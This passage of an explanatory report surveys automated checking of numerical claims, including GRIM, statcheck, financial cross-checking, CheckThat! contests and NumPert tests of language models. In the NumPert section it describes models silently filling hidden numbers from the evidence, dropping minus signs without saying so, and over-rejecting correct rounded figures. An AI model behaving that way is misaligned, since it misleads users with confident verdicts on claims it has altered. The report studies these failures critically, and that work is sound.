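The paper's opening examples are not much like charts. In one, a model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, and in the other it has to name the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Neither requires estimating a value from a scale, but some of the skills overlap, since matching a line to a legend also depends on identifying colours. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and the same kind of error could make a model lose track of one line among several. The results are therefore a reason to doubt that models can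 do the first two steps of the solar example, finding the bars and matching them to the legend, but they provide little evidence about the third.

The finding about extra reasoning fits MuSciClaims, where asking models to explain their decisions helped only slightly. o3's large gain on ClimateViz seems to conflict with it, but may have come from the steps after reading the chart. Reasoning can help a model choose the right comparison, but if the model has misread 20 as 21, careful division will still give 1.95.

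Tools that let a model enlarge an image or measure it with code might help more. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models such tools for 161 tasks on scientific images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 tasks (64%) correctly in all three repeats. More inspection did not reliably improve the results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only 60%, compared with 59%.

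## Checking whether a document's own numbers agree

Software can find some numerical errors without any outside evidence, because related figures in the same document should agree. If a company reports that its sales rose 25%, from $50 million to $60 million, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, since an increase from 50 to 60 is 20%. The best-known tools check research papers and financial reports, which contain many related figures in fairly regular formats.

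### GRIM: is the average possible?

Brown and Heathers introduced GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", in *The GRIM Test*. It checks averages of whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave a mean rating of 5.19. Each rating is a whole number, so their sum must be one too. The test has four steps:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
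2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 145 and 146.
3. Divide each by 28 and round to two decimals. 145/28 gives 5.18 and 146/28 gives 5.21.
4. Compare the results with the reported mean. Neither is 5.19, so no set of 28 whole-number ratings can have that mean.

The test loses power as the sample grows. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a random wrong ending has a 72% chance of being impossible. For a sample of N people, up to 100:

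share of two-decimal means that are impossible = 1 − N/100

With 90 people the share is 10%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible. Averaging several questions has the same effect as adding people. If the 28 people each answered four questions, there are 112 answers, and 581/112 does round to 5.19.

An impossible mean can be a minor mistake. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the mean could be 140/27, which rounds to 5.19. The paper would then have the wrong sample size for that question but the right mean.

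Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. They could test only 71 of them, but 36 of those seemed to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

### statcheck: does the p-value fit?

The statcheck program (unrelated to the French StatCheck system for official statistics) recalculates the results of statistical tests. Psychologists usually report a test in a standard format, such as t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. The 2.0 is the test statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the random variation in the data. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of participants. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so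 a program can recalculate it.

As Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) explain in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, statcheck converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one. For example, if an article reports F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23, the recalculated p-value is .045. This is a "gross inconsistency" because the recalculation changes the result from non-significant to significant.

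If a paper reports "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", statcheck accepts the result even though the p-value recalculated from 2.0 is .055. The 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 to .0498, and part of that range is below .05.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It found 258,105 results that it could read, in 16,695 of the articles:

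| | Any inconsistency | Gross inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with readable results | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| Individual p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |

About nine in ten p-values were correct, but a typical article contains about 11 of them, so half the articles had at least one error. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). This could mean that researchers check welcome results less carefully, or that journals prefer to publish them. The error rates did not generally rise between 1985 and 2013.

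### The dispute over false alarms

In 2016 the German Psychological Society objected to the posting of statcheck reports on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers. It argued that a false alarm could damage a researcher's reputation before anyone corrected it.

The society cited the psychologist Thomas Schmidt, who had pointed out in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that the program can't handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run several tests are more likely to get a significant result by chance, so they often adjust for this. The simplest method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which turns .02 into .06 if there are three. statcheck calculates .02 and flags the reported .06, although the researcher adjusted it correctly.

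The program's developers answered in their *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that they had published its limitations and that no known bug noticeably affected their estimates. They had originally found "Bonferroni", the name of the most common correction, in only 0.3% of the articles. In a follow-up study, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they conceded that corrections were more common than that figure suggested, but showed that corrections did not explain the high error rates.

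In the follow-up, statcheck caught 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies and correctly passed 96% to 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings. Böschen (2024) reports in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* that Schmidt reanalysed the study's results and found that the program caught only 52% of errors.

Both sides can be right. In an article for Impact of Social Sciences (2018), Nuijten estimated that statcheck detects roughly 60% of reported statistics. If it catches 85% of the errors in those, it catches about 51% of all errors, so Schmidt was probably including the results it didn't detect. Suppose statcheck reads 1,000 p-values, of which 50 are wrong. At the low end of the developers' own range, it catches about 43 of the 50 but also falsely flags 38 of the 950 correct ones. Only 53% of its flags are then correct, which is good enough for an author checking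 a draft but not for accusing someone in public.

The missed results are mostly in tables or in slightly different formats. Böschen showed that replacing a comma with a semicolon is enough to hide a result from the program. When he labelled invented results with each letter of the alphabet, in upper and lower case, the program misread 43 of the 52 as chi-square tests. Böschen, who developed a rival extractor, wrote the examples himself, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in real papers.

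Journals seem to benefit from using statcheck. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted it and two similar journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used statcheck. But the journals chose whether to adopt it, so other changes in their editing may explain part of the difference.

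### Totals and growth rates in financial reports

Financial reports rarely contain p-values, but they are full of totals, shares and growth rates. Cao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automatic Numerical Cross-Checking*, proposed extracting the formulas that a report's sentences imply. For the sales example at the start of this section, the software would:

1. Find the three numbers and what each one measures.
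2. Use the words "rose" and "from" to choose the formula for percentage growth.
3. Put in the figures, taking them from a table if the sentence leaves them out: (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.
4. Compare the result with the stated 25%, allowing for rounding, and flag the difference.

Tables imply formulas too. In the earlier table of unemployment by district, the northern total of 30.8 thousand should equal 12.2 + 8.1 + 10.5, and it does. The overall rate is total unemployment divided by the total labour force, or 30.8 / 600 = 5.1%. Software that instead added the district rates of 6.1%, 5.4% and 4.2% would get a meaningless 15.7% and flag a correct table.

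*Numerical Formula Recognition from Tables* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses a table's labels and layout, but not its numbers, to identify formulas such as a total being the sum of its parts. This is sensible because a program that looked for numbers that add up would miss the formula whenever the total was wrong, which is the error the check is meant to find.

A simpler check is whether a figure is the same everywhere it appears. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) does this for German company reports. It matches financial indicators in the text with those in the tables, then compares their values after adjusting for scale, such as thousands or millions.

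*Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) matches figures that refer to the same fact in different tables. The mining company BHP, for instance, gives its 2024 net assets of $49,120 million in three tables of its annual report. Comparing matching figures is trivial, but finding them is hard, because a Chinese auditor's report contains about 8,800 numbers on average and only about one possible pair in 73,000 refers to the same fact.

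The system first uses embeddings to discard unlikely pairs of numbers, then uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge the rest. It hides the numbers from this model so that the model can't simply match equal values. The F1 scores were 87 to 92 on three kinds of financial document, and each document took about 41 seconds. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, 90.0% of the trained model's matches were correct, and it found 92.9% of the true matches. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's o1, without special training, were 76.8% and 78.0%.

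These scores measure how well the system matches figures, not how well it finds errors. A false match will tend to look like an inconsistency, because two different facts usually have different values. Judging by its scores on auditor's reports, the system would make about 140 false matches per report, most of which could become false alarms that an auditor has to dismiss.

Pang and colleagues' paper contains an error of the kind it is about. It defines the false positive rate as 1 minus precision and gives o1's as 22.6%, but its table lists o1's precision as 76.8%, which makes the rate 23.2%. They seem to have subtracted the F1 score of 77.4% instead, and to have done the same for their own model, giving 8.6% where the table implies 10.0%. Correcting the figures doesn't change which model has the lower rate, and many such errors similarly leave the comparison unchanged.

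### Language models as error finders

A language model can look for many kinds of inconsistency at once, including a number in the abstract that doesn't match a table. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 first to list possible errors in a published AI paper and then to remove false alarms from the list. They checked 316 of the remaining flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%), though they may have been a little generous because they were judging their own system.

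To see what the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had helped write. The system found 60.0% of them. The planted errors also included faulty proofs and wrong cross-references, and there is no separate score for numerical errors. The system found 61.9% of the errors in tables and figures, the closest category, which includes wrong calculations and mismatches with the text.

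*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, which is to locate errors that language models inserted into papers to undermine their main claims. Across 713 test cases, the best model, GPT-5, located the error 39.1% of the time when allowed to name up to ten suspicious passages per case. Someone using it this way might have to read ten passages per paper and would still miss most of the inserted errors.

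Measuring false alarms is expensive because experts have to check every flag. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) replaces the experts with a vote among several language models, which gives only a rough estimate. Scoring numerical errors separately would also help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) deliberately inserts them as separate error types. In one example, the abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still show 2.25. In another, the altered sentence calls a difference significant and gives a p-value of .08.

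Newer models have overtaken GPT-5 and may well find more errors. For the kinds of error that statcheck and GRIM cover, though, combining language models with ordinary code would make more sense. Böschen suggests that language models could help extract results in a wider variety of formats. Ordinary code could then recalculate them exactly, which would address the program's main weakness while keeping its reliable arithmetic.

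### Consistent figures can still be false

All these checks compare a document with itself, so passing them doesn't show that a figure is true. If someone invents a set of ratings and calculates the mean and p-value correctly, the results will pass both GRIM and statcheck. If a company records the wrong revenue and copies it into every table, the figure will pass a cross-check. A consistency checker can therefore report whether it found an inconsistency, but it should never give the verdict True.

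One of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues examined reported using the first 15 million pairs from a dataset of 30 million. Those two figures are compatible, but the dataset actually had only about 0.3 million pairs. GPT-5 caught the mistake without a search tool, so it must have learned the dataset's size in training. GRIM or statcheck could not have supplied that outside evidence.

Correcting an inconsistency can make a document worse. The manual *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do* points out that the program can't identify which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who means to write F(2, 56) = 12.03, p < .001, but types 1.203. The program would flag the p-value, although it is correct. If the author then changed it to .31 to fit the mistyped 1.203, the result would pass the check, but the paper would wrongly report a significant result as nonsignificant.

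## How reliably language models judge numerical claims

Most of the systems described so far use a language model to decide the verdict. Even with the right evidence, the model can misread a number, treat an important difference as minor, or reject a correct figure. Tests have found all three errors, though some of the test scores are less informative than they look.

### How a model reads digits

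A language model receives a number as tokens, the pieces that software splits text into, rather than as a value. A long number usually becomes several tokens. If the software groups digits in threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 then stands for 1.23 million in the first number and 12,300 in the second. Grouping from the right, as commas do in ordinary writing, gives 1, 234 and 567 for the first number and 12 and 345 for the second, so the last token always counts units and the one before it always counts thousands.

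Earlier research found that splitting from the right helps language models with arithmetic. Heil and Pramov (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, tested whether it also helps with fact-checking. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a classifier that can read up to 8,192 tokens where older ones stop at 512, on QuanTemp claims with evidence they had retrieved themselves. They also tested whether the classifier did better with more evidence and a longer limit on its input. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 100:

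| Digits split from the | Snippets per claim | Token limit | Training claims | Validation claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 256 | 50 | 52 |
| Left | up to 9 | 1,024 | 64 | 52 |
| Right | 3 | 256 | 38 | 45 |
| Right | up to 9 | 1,024 | 42 | 47 |

The extra evidence helped the model fit its training claims but made no difference on the validation claims, which it had not trained on. Splitting from the right lowered the validation score by 5 to 7 points. With the shorter input, nearly all of the loss came from true claims, where F1 fell from 37 to 16. (The paper's introduction names right-to-left splitting with long input as the best configuration, but its own results put that near the bottom.)

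This test put right-to-left splitting at a disadvantage because ModernBERT had learned language with numbers split its usual way, and the new splits produced unfamiliar combinations of tokens. Training also stopped after two passes through the data, compared with five or six for the other runs, and the low training scores suggest the model never learned the task properly. A model that used right-to-left splitting from the start might do better.

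Heil and Pramov mainly blame weak evidence. When they kept another classifier the same but replaced the contest's evidence with their own, its score fell from 56 to 52. They also plotted the embeddings of the claims without evidence. The false claims were noticeably separate from the rest, while true and conflicting claims overlapped. This fits the earlier finding that a claim's wording reveals a good deal about its label.

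### The CheckThat! contest of 2025

In the contest that V and colleagues organised, each claim came with the top 100 snippets from a keyword search. Teams could reorder these or search the full collection themselves, and could use any model to reach a verdict. Thirteen teams submitted 258 valid runs, and macro-F1 determined the ranking. The "always False" column below is calculated from the number of test claims with each label.

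| Language | Test claims | Labels | Always False | Second place | Winner (LIS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,656 | 3 | 25.57 | 55.70 | 59.54 |
| Spanish | 1,806 | 3 | 30.67 | 35.95 | 50.34 |
| Arabic | 482 | 2 | 36.41 | 63.52 | 96.15 |

Some teams did no better than a program that always answers False. The last-placed English entry scored 25.57, the same as such a program would, and the third-placed Spanish team scored lower than the program, at 24.41.

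LIS, a team from a French computer science laboratory, was the only team whose English results beat the small classifier that V and colleagues published in 2024, and its lead was not statistically significant. A much larger model from 2025 therefore brought little measurable progress on this task.

The Arabic score is not comparable with the others because it leaves out Conflicting, LIS's weakest label, which had an F1 of 32.5 in English and 27.1 in Spanish. But the missing label does not explain the whole gap. Averaging only the True and False scores gives LIS about 73 in English and 62 in Spanish, still far below the Arabic score of 96. The second-placed Arabic team had the same two labels and scored only 63.52.

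V and colleagues attribute LIS's result to its better search and its fine-tuning. The Arabic claims came from news outlets, social media and fact-checking websites, and if the true ones came mostly from one kind of source and the false ones from another, the fine-tuned model could also have learned to tell them apart by style. Running the model on the Arabic claims without evidence would help to settle this.

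### Why one entry held up and another collapsed

Le, Badache and colleagues (2025), in *LIS at CheckThat! 2025*, describe the winning system:

1. A language model with 32 billion parameters writes three questions about the claim.
2. The software joins each question to the claim and uses embedding search to find the single best snippet for it.
3. A second model with 24 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the contest's training claims, reads the claim, questions and snippets and gives a label.

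The team tested three and five questions on the development claims, which the organisers had set aside for such choices, and chose three. In English the scores were nearly equal (61.3 against 61.1). In Spanish the system scored 57.4 with three questions and 44.0 with five, but some of that difference may be luck, because only 30 of the 377 Spanish development claims were true and only 48 were conflicting. The LIS system also differs from the 2024 classifier in its questions, its search and its judge, so we can't tell from its score which of these changes helped.

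LIS's English score slipped by less than two points between the development claims and the test. The team behind *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* reported 94.5 on its own validation claims and then scored 42.4 on the test, finishing ninth of ten. Both teams fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone, so the training method can't be the main difference. ClaimIQ's other results are more revealing:

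| ClaimIQ's use of Llama 3.1 8B | Evidence | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Three sentences | 45.3 | 41 |
| Prompted only | Full document | 60.9 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned | Three sentences | 64.2 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned | Full document | 94.5 | 42 |

V and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning larger language models can lead to overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't apply to new data. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but the prompted model had no training on these claims and still lost 21 points with full documents. Its F1 on conflicting claims fell from 49.6 to 3.

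The full documents in the validation data were evidently far more helpful than those in the test data. They may have contained leakage, which a fine-tuned model would learn to exploit. The prompted model, which was given three sentences as evidence, did not have this advantage, and its score fell by only about four points from validation to test.

The 94.5 also fails the kind of consistency check described in the previous section. It should be the average of three F1 scores, 89.9, 93.0 and 82.3, but their average is 88.4. Every other validation score in that comparison matches the average of its F1 scores.

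### NumPert changes the numbers

A good score on ordinary claims doesn't show that a model uses the figures. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested this by altering the numbers in QuanTemp claims while leaving the evidence unchanged. They started with 260 true and 604 false claims, excluding conflicting ones, and checked the altered claims by hand. The evidence seems to be the text of the fact-checks, so poor search results would not explain a model's errors.

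They used six alterations. Three of them have a version that keeps a true claim true and a version that makes it false:

| Alteration | Still true | Now false | True claims altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 12 → twelve | 12 → fifteen | 213 |
| Rounding | 1,025 dollars → about 1,000 dollars | 1,025 dollars → about 1,200 dollars | 170 |
| Range | 25% → between 20 and 30% | 25% → between 30 and 40% | 188 |
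| Random number | – | 100,000 → 423,823 | 213 |
| Hidden number | – | 100,000 → ###### | 213 |
| Reversed sign | – | 4% → −4% | 51 |

Aarnes and Setty also altered the false claims, and the larger models still rejected over 90% of them in most cases. This is unsurprising because those claims were already false. The true claims are a better test because altering them made them false. The next table gives the percentage of original true claims that each model accepted, followed by the percentage of altered versions that it rejected. The models received instructions but no solved examples.

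| Model | Originals accepted | Random number | Range | Rounding | Number in words | Reversed sign | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 89 | 92 | 94 | 86 | 33 | 20 |
| o3 | 76 | 89 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 25 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 97 | 93 | 95 | 84 | 55 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 73 | 47 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 79 | 75 | 68 | 57 | 25 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 91 | 82 | 88 | 69 | 63 | 11 |
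| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 86 | 88 | 88 | 89 | 78 | 34 | 12 |

GPT-5 rejected 89% of the claims with a random wrong number, so it was clearly comparing figures with the evidence most of the time. But it accepted about one in ten, even though the text it was given usually contained the correct figure.

Aarnes and Setty measure robustness as the difference between a model's score on the original claims (the first column) and its score on each set of altered claims (the other columns). This can mislead, because the correct answer is True for the originals and False for the altered claims. A model that answers False too readily will score low on the originals and high on the altered claims, so it will appear to improve when the numbers change. This partly explains GPT-5's apparent gain of 13 points on random numbers.

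The column for numbers in words is also misleading, because its lower scores probably reflect tolerance for small differences more than trouble with words. The false numbers in these claims were only 10% higher than the originals, while those in the rounded claims were off by 40% or 50% before rounding. When the researchers put correct numbers into words, the models accepted the claims about as often as they accepted the originals.

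One of these claims shows how hard it is to choose the right tolerance. It said that some states were getting more than $330,000 in federal stimulus money per COVID-19 case while New York was getting only about $13,200. The original figures were $300,000 and $12,000. Gemini noticed the difference and called the claim "essentially true", which counts as an error. Both figures are 10% too high, so the other states still get 25 times as much as New York. A newspaper should correct the dollar amounts, but it would be harsh to call the speaker's point false.

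### Is a hidden number false?

The models score lowest on claims with hidden numbers, and these scores are the hardest to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the claim says that Wembley Stadium has a seating capacity of ######, and the evidence puts the capacity at 90,000. Nobody can judge this claim true or false, because the number that needs checking is missing. The sensible verdict is "not enough information", but the models had to choose between True and False.

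GPT-5's 20% is therefore a poor measure of how often it makes mistakes on such claims. Still, how models reached the answer True is worrying. In a claim that state offices had spent "more than $#########" on vehicles, Gemini filled the gap with $11 million, a figure it found in the evidence, and declared the claim true. The same thing could happen in real use if a scanned document has an illegible figure or a transcript leaves one out, and the reader would see a confident verdict on a claim that the model had completed itself.

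The reversed signs are a fairer test. If the evidence gives inflation as 2.9%, a claim of −2.9% is wrong. Models often treated the minus sign as a typing error or a misplaced hyphen, which is sometimes reasonable with text from the web, where a dash before a number may be punctuation. But removing the sign without reporting the change can turn a fall into a rise. A checker should judge the claim as written and flag any suspected typing error in its verdict.

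Only 51 claims have reversed signs, though, because the researchers altered only percentages. GPT-5's 33% represents 17 claims. With so small a sample, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%, so the ranking of models in that column is unreliable. The general weakness is clearer, since no model rejected even two thirds of these claims when given no examples.

### Rejecting correct figures

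A model can catch more wrong numbers simply by becoming stricter, and it will then reject more claims that are right. Ranges show this well, since the same 188 true claims have a correct and an incorrect version. Averaging the two percentages gives each model's accuracy across both:

| Model | Correct ranges accepted | Wrong ranges rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78 | 91 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 78 | 88 | 83 |
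| GPT-5 | 73 | 92 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 82 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 91 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 | 93 | 69 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at rejecting wrong ranges and the worst at accepting correct ones. It had accepted 83% of the original claims, but it rejected many of these when a figure such as "25 percent" was replaced with a correct range such as "between 20 and 30 percent". Correct rounding had a similar but smaller effect, lowering the acceptance rate from 83% to 61% for Gemini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-4o.

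Restating a figure as a correct range or rounding it correctly barely changed the verdicts of GPT-5 and o3. They rejected about a quarter of the true claims, whether the figures were restated or left in their original form. This matters for fact-checking because politicians often round figures, and a tool that rejects "about 1,000" when the evidence has 1,025 would soon lose its users.

Aarnes and Setty then added a sentence warning the models that the numbers in the evidence might not match the claim, followed by one solved example of each alteration. With these additions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning rejected 88% of reversed signs, up from 59%, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning rejected 68% of hidden numbers, up from 16%.

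However, all six examples had the answer False, so the models may have learned mainly to give that answer more often. The same instructions lowered Gemini's acceptance of unaltered true claims from 72% to 63%, and Qwen's acceptance of correct ranges from 62% to 44%. Including examples of correct rounding and correct ranges, labelled True, might have brought much of the benefit while leading the models to reject fewer correct claims.

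Fine-tuning is another option, but a fine-tuned model also needs testing on correct figures in unfamiliar forms.

### When longer reasoning goes wrong

In the NumPert tests, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B wrote more before answering when it was wrong (an average of 876 tokens) than when it was right (397). An extreme case was a claim about 34,000 veterans losing health insurance, when the evidence gave at most 23,000. Qwen wrote nearly 7,000 tokens, mentioned the 23,000 figure 198 times and still got it wrong. With the warning and examples, it rejected the claim in about 200 tokens.

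Aarnes and Setty call this overthinking. The averages don't prove that long reasoning causes errors, because difficult claims probably lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes. One of their examples is also doubtful, a claim that young people had taken more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities. The figures in the evidence are 1.1 million and 2.5 million, which support the claim as quoted, yet they fault the model for not rejecting it. Either they quoted the wrong version of the claim or the test's label is wrong. If the label is wrong, the model's hesitation was justified.

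### Several attempts and a verifier

Another way to use more computing time is to have the model check the same claim several times. This is a form of test-time compute, which means using more computation to answer without retraining the model. The software raises the model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, so that the attempts differ. The software must then choose a final verdict from the results.

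The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of claim and makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If a model judges a claim correctly 60% of the time, taking the majority verdict from five independent attempts raises its accuracy to 68%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%. There is still a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one of the five attempts is right, so a system that could recognise the right attempt would do far better than a vote.

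A verifier is a second model that learns to score lines of reasoning. It is trained on many attempts, each labeled by whether it reached the correct verdict. For a new claim, it scores all the attempts, and the system returns the verdict of the highest-scoring one. Chungkham and colleagues applied this to numerical claims in *Think Right, Not More*, mentioned earlier. The gain will be smaller than in the example because the attempts are not independent. They all come from the same model and the same evidence, so a misleading snippet can lead all of them to the wrong verdict.

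The 2026 CheckThat! contest builds on that work. Struß and colleagues supplied 20 attempts by GPT-4o mini for each training claim, with 8,000 claims in English, 3,260 in Arabic and 2,808 in Spanish. Teams had to train a verifier that ranks the attempts and to derive a verdict from those at the top. The organisers score the verdicts by macro-F1 and the ranking mainly by recall at 5:

recall at 5 = correct attempts in the top five / all correct attempts

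If the organisers use the standard definition of this measure, a perfect verifier scores 1 on a claim when 5 of the 20 attempts are correct, but at most 5/20, or 0.25, when all 20 are correct. The easiest claims therefore have the lowest maximum scores. Comparisons between teams are still fair because everyone ranks the same attempts, but the score is not a success rate. The contest also reports mean reciprocal rank, which doesn't have this problem. For each claim, it gives 1 if the top-ranked attempt is correct, 1/2 if the first correct attempt is second, and so on.

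CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026) is meant to assess the quality of the reasoning as well as the verdict, but it counts an attempt as correct if it leads to the right verdict. A sample entry shows why reasoning quality and verdict accuracy can differ. The claim is about a photo, supposedly from a hacked account, of a man with five other people, and its label is Conflicting. Of 15 attempts, nine end in False and six in Conflicting, so a majority vote would give the wrong verdict. The verifier's choice in the sample is also wrong.

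Yet the reasoning in the attempts is nearly the same. Again and again it includes the point that the evidence doesn't mention the photo, but the attempts use different labels for missing evidence. The contest has no label for "not enough information", so a verifier trained on such cases learns how the contest labels them instead of how to recognise a better argument. Spurious programs for tables present the same difficulty.

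### Chatbots and agents in late 2026

Models have improved a good deal since the NumPert tests, and many people now check figures with chatbots that can search the web. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is the first report from a benchmark for such tools. Over ten weeks, the charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. Its staff scored repeated answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (including balance on political questions).

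The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed that a figure or policy had changed. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For a numerical claim, these are errors of time frame and place, which better arithmetic would not fix.

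Asking the same questions daily is a good idea because a single test can't show whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day. However, ten weeks of daily testing could produce about 1,500 answers per chatbot and still cover only 22 questions, some of which aren't about numbers. The benchmark is therefore better suited to finding recurring weaknesses than to estimating how often a chatbot is wrong about statistics.

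Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports "dozens of major errors" in an earlier trial in 2026, in which chatbots assessed false claims. Full Fact's account of that trial is about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes, so it provides little evidence of how well chatbots judge statistics.

Outdated figures are a persistent problem. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, one chatbot gave £7,500 as the amount above which political parties must declare a donation. That was correct until November 2023, when the threshold rose to £11,180. A search may fail to correct this error because many older web pages would give the same figure.

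Language models can also miss a wrong number when the question is not about that number. The consumer organisation Which? tested several AI tools on everyday topics, including ISAs, British savings accounts with a yearly limit on tax-free deposits. TechRound reports that the testers deliberately mentioned an allowance of £25,000 when the real one was £20,000, and that ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting it. A fact-checking system that first extracts every quantity would at least have flagged the £25,000 for checking.

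Agents built specifically for fact-checking may do much better than general chatbots. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) makes the boldest case for them. Caulfield, who has eight years of experience with automated fact-checkers, tuned an agent on about two hundred examples and left it to check 82 new photos from X overnight. He judged the results far better than nearly anyone could produce by hand. He predicts that every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process by the middle of 2027.

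Some of the agent's checks are impressive. One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game together in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not go on sale until June 2005, as well as an interview suggesting that the two had met around 2009. To check this temporal claim, the agent had to work out for itself which dates mattered.

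But Caulfield graded his own system, gives no count of its errors, and says the results still need human validation. Even if all 82 checks were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%.

The bigger difficulty is that checking photos differs from checking statistics. An agent can often settle a claim about a photo by finding the original, and Caulfield notes that many of his checks relied on earlier debunkings of the same or a similar image. Finding an official figure may not be enough to check a statistic, and we can't tell from 82 photos how the agent would choose between U-5 and U-6 for the Ohio claim.

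## Correct figures that give a false impression

In a Republican presidential debate in 2007, Rudy Giuliani said that adoptions in New York City "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor. The city's figures do show 66.5% more adoptions in 1996–2001 than in 1990–1995. But Giuliani took office in 1994, so the earlier period covers four years under his predecessor and his own first two.

A checker that only looks for the claimed number would call this true. Wu, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Fact Checking through Query Perturbations*, use the claim to show why that is not enough:

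| Comparison | Chosen by | Change in adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 with 1996–2001 | Giuliani | +66.5% |
| Start with end of his time in office | FactCheck.org | +17% |
| His first term with his second | Wu and colleagues | −1% |

All three calculations are correct, but adding up six years at a time hides a fall in adoptions. They grew until 1997, when there were about 4,000, and then fell to about 2,700 in 2001.

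Speakers can also choose whom to compare. A television ad in 2010 said that Jim Marshall, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, "voted the same as Republican leaders 65 percent of the time". That was his rate of agreement with the Republican leader John Boehner in 2010 alone. His rate since 2007 was 56%, and even Jim Clyburn, the Democrats' whip, had voted with Boehner 44% of the time. An earlier ad had attacked Marshall for voting with the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi almost 90% of the time. Both figures could be correct because many votes in Congress are uncontroversial.

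A correct average can mislead when the mix of people it covers changes. Suppose a firm has 50 senior staff earning $80,000 each and 50 junior staff earning $40,000, so average pay is $60,000. A year later it has 70 seniors on $78,000 and 30 juniors on $39,000. Average pay has risen to $66,300, although pay at both levels has fallen. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* presents software that looks for this kind of problem by breaking down an overall figure and searching for large sub-groups that contradict the claim.

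### Treating a claim as an adjustable query

Wu and colleagues write a claim as a database query with parameters that the software can change. For the adoption claim, the query is:

ratio = adoptions in the w years ending in year t / adoptions in the w years ending in year t − d

Giuliani's version has w = 6, t = 2001 and d = 6, which gives 1.665. Changing w and d to 4 compares his two terms and gives 0.99. This method, called query perturbation, reruns a query with different parameters to test whether the conclusion holds. The data stays fixed, so the method does not test whether revised data would change the answer.

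The software needs two more things. One is a measure of how much each alternative strengthens or weakens the claim, which here is:

relative strength = new ratio / claimed ratio − 1

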